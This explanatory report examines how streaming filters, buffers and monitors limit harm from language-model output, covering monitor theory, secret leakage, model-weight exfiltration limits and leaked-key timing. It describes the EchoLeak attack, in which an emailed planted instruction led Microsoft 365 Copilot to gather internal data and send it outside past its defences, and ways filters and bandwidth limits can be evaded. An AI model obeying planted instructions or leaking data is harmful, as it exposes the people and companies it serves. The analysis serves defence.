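# Which AI harms are already done once the first token is out, and which can still be stopped

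## What happens between a model producing a token and someone being affected?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. Many products pass each piece on to the user while the model is still working on the rest. Harmful output does its damage at different speeds. A leaked password gives away an account within a few characters. Instructions for making a weapon are of little use until a good part of them has arrived, and a command to delete a customer database does nothing until another program runs it. Companies that run language models put checks at several points along the way, and whether a check prevents a particular harm depends on how much output has already gone out when the check takes effect.

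### A chat reply, from prompt to screen

When someone types a question into a chatbot, software on the provider's server first splits it into tokens, the units in which the model handles text. A token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. Common words are usually a single token, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token in mid-sentence, and "flugelhorn", which is four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, which makes a paragraph about 100 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words for 100 tokens.

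The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary (the fixed set of tokens it can use), the probability that this token comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x stands for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply, each step draws

yₜ ~ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the loop stops when the model produces a marker for the end of the reply. So the whole prompt is there before any of the reply exists, while a check that looks at the reply at step t has only the first t tokens to go on. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, start from this asymmetry in designing a filter for unfinished replies.

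All of this happens on the provider's server, and sending a token from there is a separate decision. Developers connect their software to OpenAI's models through an API. By default, the API generates the entire output before sending it, according to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*. Developers who want the text sooner can turn on streaming, and the server then sends it piece by piece. In OpenAI's example, a joke arrives in twelve pieces, most of them a single word.

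A token's release is the moment it leaves the provider's control. A recipient's exposure is everything they have received so far, read or unread. A token that the model has generated but the server still holds cannot affect anyone outside the provider. People often say that a model "emitted" some text, which could mean either that the model generated it or that it was released. When discussing harm to a recipient, "emitted" has to mean "released".

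The gap between generation and release can be very large. Many current models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI does not show these as answer text. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a benchmarking firm's page on an OpenAI model that GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced, gives a wait of 3 seconds for the first token of an answer at the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at the highest. The model's visible output runs at about 45 tokens a second. If the hidden part runs at a similar speed, something like 9,000 tokens come and go before the user sees a word. A dangerous recipe somewhere in those 9,000 tokens, followed by a refusal, would leave the user with the refusal. (Some providers do share reasoning tokens, and once shared they count as released like any others.)

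A service that streams text may or may not check it before the user sees it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for the OpenAI models that Microsoft resells through its Azure cloud service, both of which feel like streaming to the user. In the default mode, the server collects text in a buffer, runs the filters on it and then releases it as a chunk. In the other, which Microsoft calls the asynchronous filter, the server sends every token immediately while the filters run alongside.

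### An agent action, from prompt to side effect

An agent is a model that a developer has connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a supplier that an offer is acceptable. The developer has given the model a list of tools, including one for sending email. The model still produces tokens one by one, but they now spell out a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of the tool, the supplier's address and the body of the message.

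At that point no email exists. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the steps that follow. The application receives the tool call, runs its own code to carry it out, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its reply to the user. Aalto University's teaching page *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* adds a step that careful developers include, in which the application inspects and validates the request before executing it. Agents often repeat this loop many times for one user request, and each round has its own release and possibly its own side effect, meaning a lasting change outside the model.

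Tool calls can stream too. OpenAI sends their arguments in fragments, followed by an event that marks them as complete. A program normally waits for that event because it can't use incomplete arguments, such as half an email address. Agent actions therefore have a natural pause between the last token and any effect, which chat lacks because a human reader starts taking in a reply with its first words. A mail program starts when the call is complete, then sends the message in a fraction of a second.

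### Four places to step in

Someone can intervene at four points on these two paths. The points differ in what there is to inspect and what has already been released.

| Point of intervention | What a check can inspect | What the recipient has if the check says stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The full prompt, none of the reply | Nothing |
| Before release | Everything generated so far, up to the whole reply | Nothing from the part held back |
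| During release | The reply up to the current token | Everything sent before the stop |
| Before execution | The complete tool call | The text of the call, but no side effect |

A check before generation has to predict from the input whether the answer will be harmful. It can miss an innocent question that draws a harmful answer, or flag an alarming one that would have drawn a good answer, but it is a first pass that takes little compute. OpenAI offers developers a library of such checks, and its *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a streaming mode in which the input checks run before anything else.

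The safest course for text is to hold back the whole reply until a check has cleared it, and OpenAI makes this the library's default. But users then wait longer to see anything. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, on its lowest effort setting, showed the first token of an answer after 2.6 seconds and completed a 500-token reply after 12.5. Holding back the whole reply would therefore add about ten seconds to the user's wait, plus the time the check takes. That delay matters in a chat window, but it shrinks as models speed up. For Celeris-1, the fastest model on the list, the difference is a third of a second, and at that speed there is little reason to stream a reply of ordinary length.

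During release, a streaming filter checks the text and can cut it off midway. The recipient still gets anything released before the cut, which Kavumba and colleagues call the "exposure window". OpenAI warns developers who choose streaming that violating content "may briefly appear" and that partial replies may be harder to evaluate than finished ones. When a developer asks OpenAI's API for moderation scores along with a reply, the scores come only after the full output is available, so a developer who streams and relies on those scores is checking text that has already been released.

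A different company from the model provider often controls the last check before a tool call runs. When a developer's own code runs the tools, the provider can't stop a call once it has left the provider's servers. A developer who skips validation therefore removes the only check on the finished command in the setting where it will run. The provider may not know, for instance, whether "delete the table" refers to a scratch copy or to the live customer records.

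### What a one-second delay costs

How much exposure matters in practice depends on who or what receives the output. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At three-quarters of a word per token, that average is about 5.3 tokens a second.

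Models stream much faster than that. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* counts the tokens that arrive per second after the first chunk, so its figures describe how fast text reaches the recipient. Suppose a filter needs one second after the first harmful token goes out to stop the stream. The model speeds below are from early November 2026 and use each model's slowest setting where there are several. The scanning speed is an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, reported by Brysbaert, who rejects most of Carver's theory that readers shift between several speeds but accepts that scanning for particular words is different from reading.

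| Recipient | Pace | Tokens after one second | Words after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading | 238 words a minute | 5 | 4 |
| Person scanning for a word | 650 words a minute | 14 | 11 |
| Program fed by GPT-6 Astra | 50 tokens a second | 50 | 38 |
| Program fed by Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 tokens a second | 89 | 67 |
| Program fed by Celeris-1 | 1,581 tokens a second | 1,581 | 1,186 |

By the time the filter reacts, a person reading the GPT-6 Astra stream has read four words, while a program connected to the same stream has received 38 words, or about 50 tokens. That is enough for a complete short tool call or a typical access key. With Celeris-1, the program has by then received as much text as a person would read in five minutes.

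GPT-6 Astra puts 50 tokens per second on the screen and the reader reads about 5.3, so the reader falls further behind as the reply goes on. If a harmful passage begins at token 200, it appears after 4 seconds and the reader gets to it after about 38 seconds. Removing the passage from the screen during the roughly 34 seconds in between would keep this reader from seeing it.

A safeguard that works only when the harm comes late in a reply may not help often, because harmful replies tend to become harmful early. Kavumba and colleagues tested their filter on a public set of 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked where the unsafe content starts, and in 91% of them it started in the first sentence. These are benchmark replies, and live traffic may differ.

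Average reading speed is also the wrong measure for very short strings. Brysbaert cites a rough estimate by the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg that the eye sees seven or eight letters clearly at each pause and pauses four or five times a second. At that rate, one second is plenty of time to read a surname, a house number or a four-digit code, especially if it stands out on the page.

### What deletion leaves behind

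If a filter finds a violation in Microsoft's asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, and it advises developers to have their applications remove any text already displayed. A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, or a little under 190 words. GPT-6 Astra streams that much in five seconds. An average reader gets through about 20 words in that time, so an application that acts on the signal at once can remove most of the passage before this reader reaches it.

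An application can remove text it has already displayed only from the screen it controls, and only if the developer has written code to do so. By then, the text has reached a machine the provider does not run. Browsers and apps keep histories, servers keep logs, and a user can copy a paragraph or take a screenshot before the text is removed. OpenAI's sample code for streaming prints each event to the developer's console as it arrives, so a second copy may exist before any filter has finished checking the text. Someone listening in on the connection would have a third. The provider cannot erase these copies by sending a later message.

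In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges for the asynchronous mode, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The tokens go out one at a time until a message flags protected material and ends the stream. By then the application has received all of the flagged text, about 990 characters. Content flagged as protected material only after it has been sent may not be covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, the company's promise to support customers who face copyright claims over the models' output.

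## How can harms be sorted by how much output has to get out?

A filter that stops a reply after 250 tokens prevents nearly all of the harm if the reply is a pirated novel, but none of it if the reply is a door code. Developers of filters mostly sort harms by subject rather than by how much output the harm requires. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open filter for streamed replies and organises its training data under 46 policies and 490 categories, with subjects such as weapons, malware and self-harm. But a bomb threat and a bomb recipe can fall under the same subject, even though the first line of the threat is enough to empty a school and the first line of the recipe is useless.

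This report sorts AI harms into five classes by how much output must get out before the damage is done. No one else seems to have published such a sorting.

- Few-token harms are complete almost at once. A delivery company's chatbot, asked about a parcel, shows the door code of the customer's neighbour.
- Length-dependent harms grow as the text does. A chatbot copies out a newspaper article that readers normally pay for.
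- Near-complete harms need almost the whole output. A forged sick note does nothing for an employee until it has the dates and the doctor's name on it.
- Execution harms start only when a program acts. An agent that is supposed to pay the electricity bill writes a bank transfer to the wrong account.
- Accumulated harms build up over many exchanges. Someone asks a chatbot with web search where an ex-partner works, a few days later when that office closes, and the week after where its staff park.

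A single reply can do harm in more than one of these ways. A threatening letter that includes the victim's address reveals the address within a few tokens, while the intimidation grows with each paragraph. The setting also matters, since "delete all files" is an execution harm only if an agent with disk access produces it as a command.

Two further questions apply to every class: whether anyone can reverse the harm, and who receives the output.

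| Example | Can anyone reverse it? | What difference does the recipient make? |
|---|---|---|
| Door code | Yes, the resident can change the code | A person may overlook it, a program stores it at once |
| Newspaper article | No, the reader has the text | A person reads one copy, a program can republish it to thousands |
| Forged sick note | Partly, if the employer later checks with the doctor | A person can write in a missing date, a program may reject an unfinished document |
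| Bank transfer | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the money moves on | Only a program with access to the account can carry it out |
| Ex-partner's routine | No, the person asking now knows it | The answers are dangerous when one person has all of them |

Reversing a harm usually depends on somebody noticing it. The resident will change the door code only if they find out that the chatbot showed it, and the company may not know either.

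### The harm curve

Lenin and colleagues define the onset of a harmful reply as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. If a reply restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure. Let H(r) be the share of the eventual harm done once r harmful tokens, counted from the onset, have gone out. H(0) is 0, and H reaches 1 when the harm is complete.

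H jumps to 1 within a few tokens for the door code, climbs steadily for the newspaper article, and stays near 0 until close to the end for the sick note. For the bank transfer, H stays at 0 until the call is complete and a program runs it.

Suppose a filter catches a share p of harmful replies and flags each of them d tokens after the onset. By then the model has generated the onset token and d more. If the provider always holds back the latest B tokens in a buffer, the number of harmful tokens that escape is

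r = max(0, d + 1 − B)

The filter averts nothing in the replies it misses. In the replies it catches, it averts whatever harm was still to come. As a share of the harm that equally harmful replies would have done with no filter at all, the harm averted is therefore

p × (1 − H(r))

In this example, p = 0.8 and d = 5, values assumed to keep the arithmetic easy. The article is 600 tokens long and each token does the same amount of harm. The transfer is a 40-token tool call that runs only when complete.

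| Output | Buffer B | Escaped tokens r | H(r) | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token door code | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 600-token article | 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 40-token tool call | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Three-token door code | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With no buffer, the filter can't stop the code because all three tokens are out before it reacts. It does about as well as its catch rate allows against the article and the tool call. With a six-token buffer, the filter can stop the code, and the text is delayed by only about an eighth of a second on a model that streams 50 tokens a second. The same buffer would add less than 0.01 for the article and nothing for the tool call.

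The tool call's good result depends on the flag arriving before the call is complete, which it does with delays of up to 38 tokens. At 39, the fortieth token has completed the call, and a program that dispatches calls immediately will have made the transfer. With a delay of 250 tokens, roughly what Microsoft allows for its asynchronous filter, the harm averted drops to 0.47 for the article and to zero for the call. A program that waits for the filter's result before dispatching avoids this problem.

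An average delay can be misleading when the curve is steep. Imagine that half of the flags come at the onset itself and half come ten tokens later, so that the average is still five. The harm averted for the article stays at 0.79, because its curve is a straight line. For the door code it rises from 0 to 0.40, since half of the time only the first of the three tokens escapes. (This treats part of a code as harmless, which is generous. If each token holds three digits of a nine-digit number, two tokens leave only 1,000 possibilities, and a program may be able to try them all.)

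Using one value of p for every output also overstates how well the filter works on short strings. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a filter that stops a reply after judging k tokens harmful, where the provider chooses k. If k is 5, a three-token answer can never trigger it, so p for such answers is zero. Lenin and colleagues required that their English filter be able to catch harmful replies of one to three tokens. It stops on a single token that scores at least 0.975, or on two in a row that each score at least 0.70. They point out that a filter that can't catch short answers can still do well on most benchmarks, because harmful answers that short are rare in the test sets. Five tokens is also an optimistic delay for some filters. Li and colleagues' filter reads 18% of a reply on average, which would be 108 tokens of the article.

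The formula does not cover harms that build up over several replies. No single answer about the ex-partner's office has an onset, so a filter that checks each reply separately has nothing to flag.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists were working on a similar problem long before chatbots. They wanted to know which rules one program, a monitor, can enforce on another while it runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that obey some rule. A safety property forbids a "bad thing". If a run σ breaks the rule, there is an identifiable point by which it has done so, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Writing σ[i] for the first i states of the run and P for the property:

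if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σ[i]β ∉ P for every continuation β

"Never show the door code" is a safety property, because once a reply has shown the code, nothing later in the reply can make it obey the rule. An unfinished reply that has broken no such rule may still have something left to do. Under "Every dose must come with a warning", for example, a reply that has given a dose can still add the warning. This rule is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as a property that every unfinished run can still satisfy if it continues in the right way. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any rule about single runs splits into one part that forbids something and one that requires something.

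Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program run step by step and can only halt it before a forbidden step. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and halt it if it then tries to send. Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule about doses and warnings, because halting after the dose leaves the reader without the warning, while halting before it cuts off replies that would have given the warning.

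Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Every violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing, just as it can't recall text that has left the server.

Schneider's monitor inspects each step before it happens. A streaming filter does the equivalent only when r = 0, which requires a buffer of at least d + 1 tokens. With a smaller buffer, the filter is weaker than Schneider's monitor and may fail to enforce even the rule about the door code.

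In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more powers. Their edit automaton can halt a program, suppress individual actions and insert new ones. They say a monitor should be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that runs that already obey the rule keep their meaning.

The extra powers add nothing if the monitor has to pass on each action of a legal run before it checks the next one. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can still enforce only safety properties. It has to change a run that looks illegal so far, and if the run later turns out to be legal, the monitor can no longer reproduce the original step by step. A service that streams with no buffer is in this position, however good its filter is at rewriting text.

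A filter could enforce the rule about doses by holding the dose in its buffer until the warning arrives, then releasing both. The reader would never see a dose whose warning didn't come. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can suppress and store a series of doubtful actions, then put them back once the whole series is legal. Databases do much the same when they hold back the changes in a transaction until it is complete.

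The method has a limit when obligations overlap. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that always opens another resource before it closes the last one. Some resource is always open, so the monitor can never safely release what it has kept. Similarly, a reply that starts on each new dose before giving the previous warning would stay in the buffer until the end. But a chat reply does end, and when every run ends, a monitor can enforce any rule that it can decide from the finished run, provided that an empty run satisfies the rule. In this idealised setting, the only drawback of checking whole replies before release is the delay.

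Actions are harder to hold back. As Ligatti and colleagues concede, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. An agent also often needs the result of one tool call before it can write the next, so holding back the first call stops the work.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. One example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each call as it comes can't enforce it, because if it allows the payment, it can't retract it later, and if it blocks the payment, it stops a legitimate transaction whose confirmation was on the way. Ray proves that such gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata.

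### Why a single reply can't show whether a secret has leaked

All of these monitors judge one run at a time, but secrecy also depends on what the system would do in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An output of 1 reveals nothing if the system chose between 0 and 1 without looking at the secret, but it reveals the secret if the system always outputs the secret bit. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what the system would have output if the secret had been 0.

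A chatbot can leak a secret this way without printing any of it. Suppose a company assistant has access to the board's files, and an employee asks it whether the Leeds office is going to close. If the assistant says "I can't discuss that" about Leeds but answers "no" for every office that is staying open, the employee can work out that Leeds is closing. A filter that checks the refusal on its own will find nothing wrong with it.

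Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by all the runs it can produce, rather than a set of permitted runs like an ordinary property. Noninterference, a classic definition of secrecy that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982, is a hyperproperty. It requires that removing every command issued by high-clearance users would change nothing that low-clearance users observe.

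Recent work on agents borrows this standard but does not fully meet it. *PACE* (2026) uses a probabilistic version as a yardstick, under which two contexts that differ only in the secret should give outputs that no observer can tell apart beyond a small margin. The paper does not claim that its own defence meets this standard. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that tracks where data came from and offers a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying, such as copying a salary into an email. The guarantee does not cover an agent that emails the payroll office only when a salary is above some limit, even though the email's existence reveals something about the salary.

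A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule than secrecy requires, as Schneider noted. The company assistant could refuse all questions about office closures. That rule is a safety property that a monitor can enforce, but employees whose offices are staying open won't get an answer either.

Harms that accumulate over several runs fit the same framework. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into k shares, with a rule that the system must not output all k across its runs. Together, k runs can break this rule even though no single run does. Clarkson and Schneider proved that treating k runs, placed side by side, as a single run turns such a rule into an ordinary safety property.

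For a chatbot provider, this would mean judging a person's conversations together, which requires storing them and recognising the person. It fails if the questions come from several accounts or go to several companies. No fixed number of conversations is always enough to compare, because a patient person can split the request into one more piece. Clarkson and Schneider show that no fixed k covers the formal counterpart, the rule that a system must not reveal all the shares of a secret, however many there are.

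### Where the comparison with language breaks down

The theory works well when the forbidden thing is an exact string or a countable action. A program can check for a known door code. It can also keep a running total to enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, which is one of Ray's examples. But Ray also considers a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved addresses, and enforcing that ban requires deciding what counts as personal data.

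Most rules about language need a judgement like that, and the models that make it are often wrong. Ray tested 23 of them on 132 short instructions, made up of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might slip in. When its threshold was calibrated to miss at most 10% of attack goals, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With so few attack goals to calibrate on, the threshold has to be cautious, so a larger sample might give a better balance. Errors also add up over a long task. A judge that misses 5% of violations has a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 independent violations (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

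Safety properties are all or nothing, but many harms are matters of degree. The rule "never show the door code" matches a harm curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single token, but the harm from the copied newspaper article doesn't jump at any one token. A publisher could set a 100-word limit for a monitor to enforce, but 101 copied words do hardly more harm than 99.

Later text can also repair some bad passages, though the definition of safety doesn't allow for this. Once Lenin and colleagues' filter fires, the reply counts as unsafe whatever follows. That is the right approach for a door code or a dangerous procedure, but a reply may instead set out a false cure for diabetes over two paragraphs and then explain why it is a myth. Someone who reads all of it is better informed, while someone whose copy ends after two paragraphs has only the false cure.

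It can also be hard to tell when to stop a reply. Lenin and colleagues give the example of one that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Schneider's monitor would let this opening pass, because nothing forbidden has happened yet and the monitor can still halt the program just before something does. In language, there may be no clear step at which the harm begins, so a filter that waits until the reply is clearly harmful may let part of the procedure out. If it acts earlier, based on what is likely to come next, it will sometimes cut off a reply that would have stayed harmless.

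Schneider's monitor ends the run when it intervenes, but after a refusal, a person can rephrase the question and an agent can try another tool call. Ray reran an agent on 949 tasks that included attacks. With a strict gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it, which Ray takes as proof that blocking a call changes what the agent does next. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be chance.

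## Which secrets are lost within a few tokens?

Some secrets fit into a single token. If someone asks a clinic's chatbot whether a neighbour has HIV and the reply starts with "Yes", that word has already revealed the diagnosis. An access key for a cloud service takes a few dozen tokens, and the file that holds a large language model would take hundreds of billions. Secrets that contain more information take more tokens to reveal, which gives a filter more time to react.

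### How much one token can reveal

In information theory, someone who gave an answer a probability of p gains log₂(1/p) bits of information when they learn that it is true. A "yes" that was as likely as a "no" gives one bit, and one name out of 500 equally likely names gives about nine.

If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry on average at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits, the information in a free choice from the whole vocabulary. Ordinary text carries far less per token because the next word is usually easy to guess. Dividing the size of a secret in bits by 17.6 gives the smallest number of tokens that could carry it. The last column of the table assumes that a token holds three digits of a code or two characters of a key, with the key written as 32 hexadecimal characters.

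| Secret | Bits | Fewest tokens | Tokens when written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a neighbour has an illness, if both answers are equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 500 employees made a complaint | 9 | 1 | 1 to 4 for a surname |
| Six-digit code | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Random 128-bit key | 128 | 8 | 16 |

Bits are a poor measure of harm. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain illness, and a chatbot answers truthfully whenever someone asks whether a patient has it. Each "yes" reveals ten bits and each "no" almost none, so the average over all patients is about a hundredth of a bit. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot leaks very little, although it has exposed every patient with the illness.

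A reply can reveal a secret without containing it. If a user asks whether a named colleague is the person who complained, the model can give the secret away by answering yes. Someone who keeps halving the list of candidates with yes-or-no questions needs at most nine answers to pick out one of 500 employees, and at most 20 to get a six-digit code. A filter that searches replies for six-digit numbers would miss this because the code never appears in a reply.

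### What half a secret is worth

If a filter cuts off a reply halfway through a secret, the damage depends on how many possibilities remain and how many of them an attacker can try. For a random secret of k bits, of which b have leaked, an attacker who can make G guesses succeeds with probability

min(1, G / 2ᵏ⁻ᵇ)

If half of a six-digit code leaks, 1,000 possibilities remain, and a program can try them all in moments if nothing limits the number of attempts. A random 128-bit key is much harder to guess from half its bits, because 2⁶⁴ possibilities remain, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all would take 585 years on a computer that tests a billion keys a second. A thousand such computers would take seven months, so the owner of a half-leaked key should still replace it.

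Many systems lock after a few wrong attempts, and that changes the harm curve for a short code. With three attempts allowed:

| Digits leaked | Codes left | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 100 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 30% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% |

A filter that lets out the first three digits of a door code and stops the rest prevents nearly all of the harm if the door limits the number of attempts, but very little if it allows unlimited attempts.

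The formula only works for random secrets, and most passwords people choose are not random. Someone who sees "Liverp" will guess "Liverpool" before trying other endings. Bank card numbers also hold less information than 16 random digits would, because the first several digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others.

RSA keys, which many websites and servers use to prove their identity, are the best-known exception among properly random keys. An RSA private key is built from two secret prime numbers, whose product is public. Cryptographers showed in the 1990s that anyone who has half the digits of one prime, from either end, can quickly work out the rest. For a typical 2,048-bit key, this means that 512 leaked bits are enough to compute another 512 that no computer could guess. They also showed that the last quarter of the private exponent, the number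 used for decryption, is enough when the public exponent is small, as it usually is. The standard file format increases the risk because it stores the same secret in several forms. The complete private exponent appears before the halfway point, so a filter that stops the file in the middle doesn't protect the key.

Unlike a surname or a diagnosis, some long keys start with a recognizable label, so a filter can stop the reply before any of the secret part is out. An RSA key file normally opens with a line that labels it as a private key, and several cloud companies each start all their access keys with the same few letters.

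### Two terabytes of model weights

The weights of a language model are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which would take about 909 billion tokens to write out even at the maximum of 17.6 bits per token. At 50 tokens a second, roughly GPT-6 Astra's speed, that would take 576 years, and with ten thousand streams running at once it would still take three weeks.

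A thief would try to copy the file directly, which is much faster. A connection that carries a gigabit per second moves two terabytes in about four and a half hours, while one limited to a megabit per second needs six months. Anthropic therefore limited how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this measure among the stricter safeguards that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Because the weights are so large, a theft has to either take a long time or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, and security staff can block traffic that looks suspicious.

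Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental, and gave no figure for the limit. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker already deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the controls and described the weights as "multi-terabyte". In that report, Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop some attackers, including state hackers who target the company specifically and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the next report on the security blog ai.rud.is, the limits remain among ten listed controls, and Anthropic has withheld its caveats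 on six of the ten.

A stolen part of the weights is probably worth much less than its share of the file, since a model with missing layers won't work until someone retrains them. But a competitor who only wants the model's abilities can get some of them by training another model on its ordinary replies. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as hacking. If each transcript ran to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million tokens, about one nine-thousandth of what the weights would take. That is too little to trigger a limit on outgoing data designed around the size of the weights.

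### Which secrets can someone replace?

A leaked password or access key is harmless once its owner has cancelled it. The disclosure is complete after a few tokens, but the damage starts only when someone uses the key. A filter that was too slow to stop the text can still trigger an alert before then. The time available depends mostly on where the key ends up.

Someone can try a key very soon after it leaks on a public website. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest times at which anyone tried decoy credentials in a test by the security company Cybenari. These were less than a minute on npm, a public library of JavaScript code; 127 seconds on GitHub, where programmers share code; 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin; and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, a store of packaged software. Because these are the fastest cases, most leaked keys presumably go untried for longer.

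Other tests on live systems found similar speeds. longform.social describes six cases from May 2026 in which someone collected decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, from servers running AI software and, 30 to 105 seconds later, checked whether they worked. The sample is small, and the interval excludes the time it took to find the keys. Attempts to use the keys continued for at least 17 hours after the server was gone, so removing the original did not disable the copies. Not everyone who tries a leaked key is a criminal. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, posted AWS keys to GitHub, the first attempts came within minutes, and nearly all of them seemed to come from a single company.

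An attacker who has a working key can also act quickly. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that in November 2025 an intruder found test credentials in a public storage folder and had full control of a company's cloud account eight minutes later.

A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, who may never notice the key in it. The times from GitHub apply when a coding agent publishes a file containing a key. If a filter flags the key five seconds after publication and software cancels it immediately, the key stops working two minutes before Cybenari's fastest GitHub visitor would have tried it. If the filter emails an administrator instead, the visitor will probably try the key before the administrator cancels it.

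Many owners never cancel their leaked keys. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) rechecked 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years. In August 2026, 88% of them (more than 9,000) still worked, and the median working key was five years old. The share for all leaked keys is probably lower, because the company's scanners had collected only keys that worked when found, which leaves out any that the owner cancelled quickly.

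People can't change a diagnosis or date of birth after it leaks, and changing a name or moving home is much harder than changing a password. How long a leaked location matters varies more. A person's current position is of little use to a stalker tomorrow, but their home address is useful until they move, and the fact that they visited an abortion clinic in March will always be true. An alarm after such secrets are released may help the victim prepare, but it can't undo the disclosure.

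The check therefore has to come before release. Amazon, for instance, doesn't offer to mask personal data in the mode of its filter that releases text immediately. (Even a well-buffered reply can give something away to an eavesdropper through the timing and size of its encrypted packets.)

### A leak that no one has to read

Reading speed matters only if a person has to read the secret for it to leak. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents for an employee. The attacker, an outsider with no access to Copilot, sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When Copilot later processed that email during a task for the employee, it could follow those instructions, collect internal information and put it into its output in a form that made other software send it outside the company.

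The paper calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open an attachment or click on a link. Copilot had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove certain content such as outside links, and browser settings that restricted where its pages could load material from. The attack got past this combination of defenses.

Checking whether the employee was allowed to see the information wouldn't have helped either, since in many cases they were. The information leaked when the surrounding software contacted an outside address, whether or not anyone had looked at the screen, so removing flagged text from the screen afterwards would be too late.

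This sort of leak may also take no more than a few dozen tokens, since a password or the name of a takeover target fits into a single web address. The most dependable protection is to block the software from contacting addresses the company hasn't approved, because this works even when every filter has misjudged the text.

### When does the law treat a disclosure as complete?

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can be at fault before anyone outside it has seen any personal data. The regulation governs the "processing" of personal data, which it defines as any operation performed on the data, including storage, retrieval and "disclosure by transmission, dissemination or otherwise making available".

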